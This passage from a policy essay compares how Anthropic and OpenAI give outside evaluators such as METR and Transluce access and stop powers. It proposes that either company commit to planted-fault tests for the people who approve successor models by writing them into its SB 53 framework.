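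Parts of this arrangement already exist, but at different companies. At Anthropic, METR has broad access and the right to publish, but the announced terms give it no power to stop a model. At OpenAI, a board committee can halt a release and will receive Transluce's complete findings, but the outsiders who report to it see much less. Neither company has announced planted-fault tests for the people who approve successor models. Either could adopt these tests now and bind itself to them by writing them into its SB 53 framework. If it later removed them, it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.
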